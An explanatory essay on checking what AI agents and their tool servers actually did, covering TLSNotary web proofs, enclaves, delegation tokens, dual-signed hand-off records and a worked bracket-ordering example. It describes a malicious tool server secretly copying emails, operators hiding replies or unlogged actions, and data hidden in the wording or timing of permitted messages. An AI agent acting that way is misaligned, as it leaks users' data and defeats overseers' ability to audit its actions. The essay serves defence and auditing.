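An agent that proves every call adds this overhead each time. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) used TLSNotary to prove that an agent's operator hadn't altered a language model's replies. The first message of a conversation took 16 to 77% longer than a direct call. The 32nd took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long as a short direct call, because the agent resends the whole conversation with each message. The paper describes the slowdown as typically less than threefold, which is true of short conversations but not of most of the long ones it measured. An operator can also hide replies it doesn't like and prove only the rest.

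Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money and cryptocurrency, was a prominent user of web proofs, relying on them to confirm customers' payments. According to TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026), it moved this check into a TEE on Amazon's cloud for speed, cutting the time from about 30 seconds to less than one. The TEE makes it harder for Peer to sign off on a false payment, but it also receives the customer's login token and reads the bank's whole reply, which previously stayed on the customer's device. TLSNotary's developers admit that they aren't neutral, and they point out that Peer's 30-second figure came from older software than theirs.

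TLSNotary has released its first beta and reports real deployments, but the software isn't yet ready for general release. It also works only with TLS 1.2, so the supplier can't use it on a website that accepts only TLS 1.3. Work on TLS 1.3 support has paused, according to the roadmap from PSE, the Ethereum Foundation team behind TLSNotary.

### Side effects that nobody reports

Reading back a result can confirm that Alice received the invoice, but not that nobody else did. Receipts don't help, because a dishonest operator writes them only for the actions it wants to report. Emirdag's IETF draft requires records of an agent's actions to make omissions detectable, but a checker can notice a missing record only by learning about the action some other way.

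Proofs of computation fail for a different reason. The operator needed the invoice to run the program, and the proof doesn't prevent the operator from also giving a copy to another program.

With an attested server, the caller can encrypt the invoice so that only the measured program can read it. Bugs or hidden instructions in that program could still leak the invoice, but restricting the program's outbound traffic can limit this risk. For example, a program inside one of Amazon's enclaves has no internet connection of its own. According to IPTF, an Ethereum privacy group, all its communication goes through one narrow, pre-defined channel. A developer could put a filter on that channel that allows connections only to the email provider. The filter has to be part of the measured program because the operator could switch off one that ran outside the enclave.

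A list of allowed destinations wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, because its hidden copies went out through the same service as the real emails. The filter would have to read every outgoing message and compare its recipients with the caller's request. It could also keep a signed count of everything that leaves the enclave, which should show one message to one address for one request to email Alice. That would be strong evidence that the server did nothing else, provided the filter has no bugs and the hardware is sound. A malicious program could still hide data in the wording or timing of permitted messages, and the filter can't control what the email provider does next.

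Callers can look for some side effects without the operator's help. If the firm has its own account with the email provider, it can read the account's whole log instead of looking up only the message to Alice. The log would include a blind copy sent through that account, but not one the operator sent from its own account.

The firm can also plant test data that nobody has a good reason to use. For instance, it could use the new email tool to send itself an invoice containing login details for a fake account. If somebody tries those details, the invoice has leaked. A link that appears nowhere else works similarly, but some mail systems automatically open links to scan them for malware, so the firm should first send a comparable invoice without the tool and see whether its link is opened.

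If no one uses the test data, the firm has learned very little. Suppose a server copies every email and a thief acts on one test email in 20. The firm would have to send 59 test emails for a 95% chance of noticing, because the chance that the thief acts on none of them is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. If the thief only stores the emails for later, no number is enough. When several companies handled the same invoice, the firm can't tell which of them leaked it.

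### When the remote agent calls a third company

In the bracket order, the buyer's agent deals only with the supplier's agent. That agent calls a tool server run by a freight-booking company, which books the carrier. Any receipt from the tool server normally goes to the supplier, and the buyer may never learn that the booking company exists. Even in Sello, which delivers receipts to an owner without the agent's help, the tool server would encrypt the receipt for the owner named in the token it received, probably the supplier in this case.

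The buyer's instructions can also get lost between companies. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how one agent may summarise a task and pass on only part of it. The next agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies its own software but not the person who requested the work. If the buyer asked for delivery to a side entrance before noon, the carrier may get only a street address, in an order from a customer the buyer has never heard of.

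Otsuka and colleagues reviewed identity standards and concluded that no deployed protocol can prove who authorised an action three or four steps down such a chain. They found no widely used token that carries a verifiable history of delegation. Companies also lack a common vocabulary for permissions, so a program can't reliably tell whether "arrange shipping" at one company allows more than "create booking" at another, and no standard ensures that different companies' logs can be matched. In a survey they cite, only 24.4% of organisations said they could fully see how their agents communicate with other agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) likewise write in *Who Governs the Machine?* that companies rarely use cryptography to verify trust between agents in a chain.

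Several proposals address the permission problem with tokens that allow less at each step. In *AIP* (2026), the first party signs a block of permissions, and each agent adds a signed block that narrows them before passing the token on. For example, the buyer could allow the supplier's agent to spend up to €200 on shipping, and that agent could allow the tool server to make one booking. The last agent can add a block about the finished work, but this is only its own signed report, so the token limits what each company may do without showing what it did.

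The supplier could also pass on evidence from companies further down. API3, which sells data feeds, recommends keeping the original source's signature attached when data change hands. For the brackets, the carrier would sign its booking confirmation *B*, and the supplier's agent would sign a reply that contains it:

*reply* = (*B*, Sign_carrier(*B*), *invoice*)

The buyer can check the carrier's signature directly if the carrier signs its confirmations, the supplier forwards them, and the buyer gets the carrier's public key from a source other than the supplier. Each confirmation should contain the buyer's order number, or the supplier could reuse an old one.

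Neither MCP nor A2A has a standard place for such evidence. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) proposes an attachment that fits into the messages of both. A receiver that requires a proof would refuse any request without one. Each company in the chain would check its neighbour's proof, which would leave a record but add a delay at every step.

Attestations are harder to pass along. Suppose the buyer checks the supplier's attestation and the supplier checks the booking company's. Whether the buyer can rely on the supplier's check depends on what the supplier checked and whether it had the authority to vouch for others. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of secure hardware for agents, calls this an open problem and says no current TEE supports such chains by itself.

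### Two signatures for each hand-off

A company further down the chain can also lie about who gave it the work. Suppose someone steals the supplier's signing key and orders a shipment in the buyer's name. If only the supplier signs the record of the hand-off, that record will look genuine. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, prevent this by requiring both companies to sign. The record contains hashes of the earlier record and of the supplier's output, so by signing it, the buyer approves that particular hand-off. Each record also includes its position in the chain, which makes missing steps detectable.

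In a test of this design, an agent passed a task to a second agent over A2A. The second agent called an MCP tool and wrote an answer with a small language model. All 30 tasks produced valid records. The checker also rejected a false hand-off made with only the second agent's key, which a simpler design with one signature accepted.

Tasks took 813 milliseconds on average with two signatures, compared with 771 without records. That comparison isn't precise, because tasks with the simpler one-signature design took longer, at 826 milliseconds. Liu and Yu also timed the making and checking of a record separately, and it took about 28 milliseconds. In another test, on three machines in different Amazon data centres, all 1,000 records were valid.

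The researchers ran every program themselves, so nobody has shown that this works between independent companies with different software and rules. The first company must also be online to sign, and if it refuses or takes too long, the hand-off fails. Two companies that collude can still fake a hand-off, and a valid record doesn't show that the work was good. In the A2A test, only the two agents signed, so the only evidence of what the tool server did was the second agent's account.

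### Action State and CCTI

In October 2026, a start-up called Action State released free tools for comparing records between companies. Gillin (2026), in *Startup Action State launches tools for verifying interactions between AI agents*, describes how the buyer signs a record of what it ordered and paid, and the seller signs a record of what it accepted and delivered. Comparing the two can reveal conflicts and gaps without either company having to give all its data to a central authority. A separate service checks the signatures and the form of the records, but it doesn't certify that the claimed outcome occurred or that the records are complete.

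The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), which announced its launch on 9 November 2026, is more ambitious, though its motivating example is also a purchase. A manufacturer's agent is considering a new supplier. The supplier's agent claims that the supplier's parts meet the specification, its emissions are low and its finances are sound, but the records that would support these claims are confidential. CCTI plans to bind such records to their sources and combine them into proofs that don't reveal the data. It then wants to find out whether agents with such proofs reach agreements they otherwise wouldn't.

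CCTI has a £2.4 million grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency but has not published any results yet. The hardest part may be the link to the physical world, because a sensor's signature on a measurement can show which device produced it, but not whether somebody put the device in the wrong place.

### Ordering 200 brackets

Suppose the buyer's agent orders 200 brackets at €14 each, plus €200 for delivery, for a total of €3,000 before tax. The supplier's agent replies "completed" and sends an invoice and a tracking number.

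To find out whether the brackets are on their way, the buyer needs only the carrier's own tracking record. That record also confirms the earlier steps, because the carrier can't have collected a parcel that nobody booked. The check works even if the supplier's agent and the booking company's tool server don't issue receipts.

A tracking number may show only that somebody printed a label, and a dishonest supplier could send the number of a real parcel going to someone else. The buyer should look for the carrier's first scan of the parcel and compare the destination and weight with the order. Even then, the box might contain scrap metal, so somebody has to open it.

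| Claim | Cheapest adequate check | Cost | Who must cooperate | What stays on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right supplier answered | Check the signature on its agent card with a key from its own website, and confirm new bank details by phone | Milliseconds, plus one phone call | Supplier | Nobody has stolen the supplier's key |
| The expected code ran | None for ordinary brackets; attestation if the drawings are secret | Nothing; for attestation, about a tenth of a second per report and a code review | For attestation, the supplier and the booking company | Both companies' software; with attestation, the hardware, its host and the reviewer |
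| The total is right | Recompute it from the agreed prices | Almost nothing | Supplier, by itemising the invoice | What the supplier really paid for delivery |
| The brackets were sent and arrived | Look up the parcel with the carrier, then count and inspect the brackets | A few lookups and some staff time | Carrier | The carrier's record, until the parcel arrives |
| Nobody did anything else | Send only the necessary data, limit what the supplier can charge, read the bank statement and plant test data | Some staff time | The buyer's bank, for the limit | Nobody copied the order or the drawings |

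The second row depends on what the buyer orders. For ordinary brackets, the buyer doesn't care which program took the order as long as the right parts arrive at the right price. If the drawings are secret, inspecting the brackets later wouldn't reveal whether anyone had copied them. The buyer then also has to find out which companies will see the drawings, because attesting the supplier's server doesn't verify the booking company's. It would be simpler for the supplier to give the booking company only the parcel's size and weight.

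A cryptographic proof of the total would add nothing, because the buyer can do the sum itself. A web proof would be worth the effort if the supplier wanted payment before the carrier collected the parcel, because the booking might then be visible only in the supplier's account.

### What to do when a check fails

Missing evidence doesn't prove that something went wrong, since a tracking number may take a few hours to appear on the carrier's website. The buyer's agent should wait for a set time and then ask the supplier about the existing order, using the same order number. Placing the order again could leave the buyer with 400 brackets. Before switching to another supplier, the buyer should cancel the order and get the cancellation in writing.

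Meanwhile the buyer should hold back the payment if the contract allows it. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the chance *q* that the shipment isn't real, the money at risk *L* and the cost of the delay *D*. Waiting is better when

*q* × *L* > *D*

If waiting costs €60, the buyer should wait when it thinks the chance of losing the €3,000 is above 2%. The chance is probably above that for an unknown supplier without a carrier scan, but probably not for one that has delivered on time for ten years.

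If the carrier has no record of the parcel after the deadline, the buyer should complain to the supplier, with which it has a contract. The supplier then has to get records from the booking company. The carrier's tracking page shows that something went wrong, but signed records of each hand-off can help show who caused it. The buyer should save its own request, every reply and the carrier's page. If it expects a dispute, it can have a notary take part in a web proof of that page, since the supplier could question a screenshot.

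Some failures call for faster action. If the signature is wrong or the bank details have changed without explanation, the agent should stop, and a person should call the supplier on a number from an earlier invoice. If the money has already gone to the wrong account, the buyer should contact its bank at once, because a thief may soon move it. If somebody uses the planted test data, the buyer should cut off every company that received the data and replace any passwords it shared with those companies, though this won't recover drawings that somebody has already copied.
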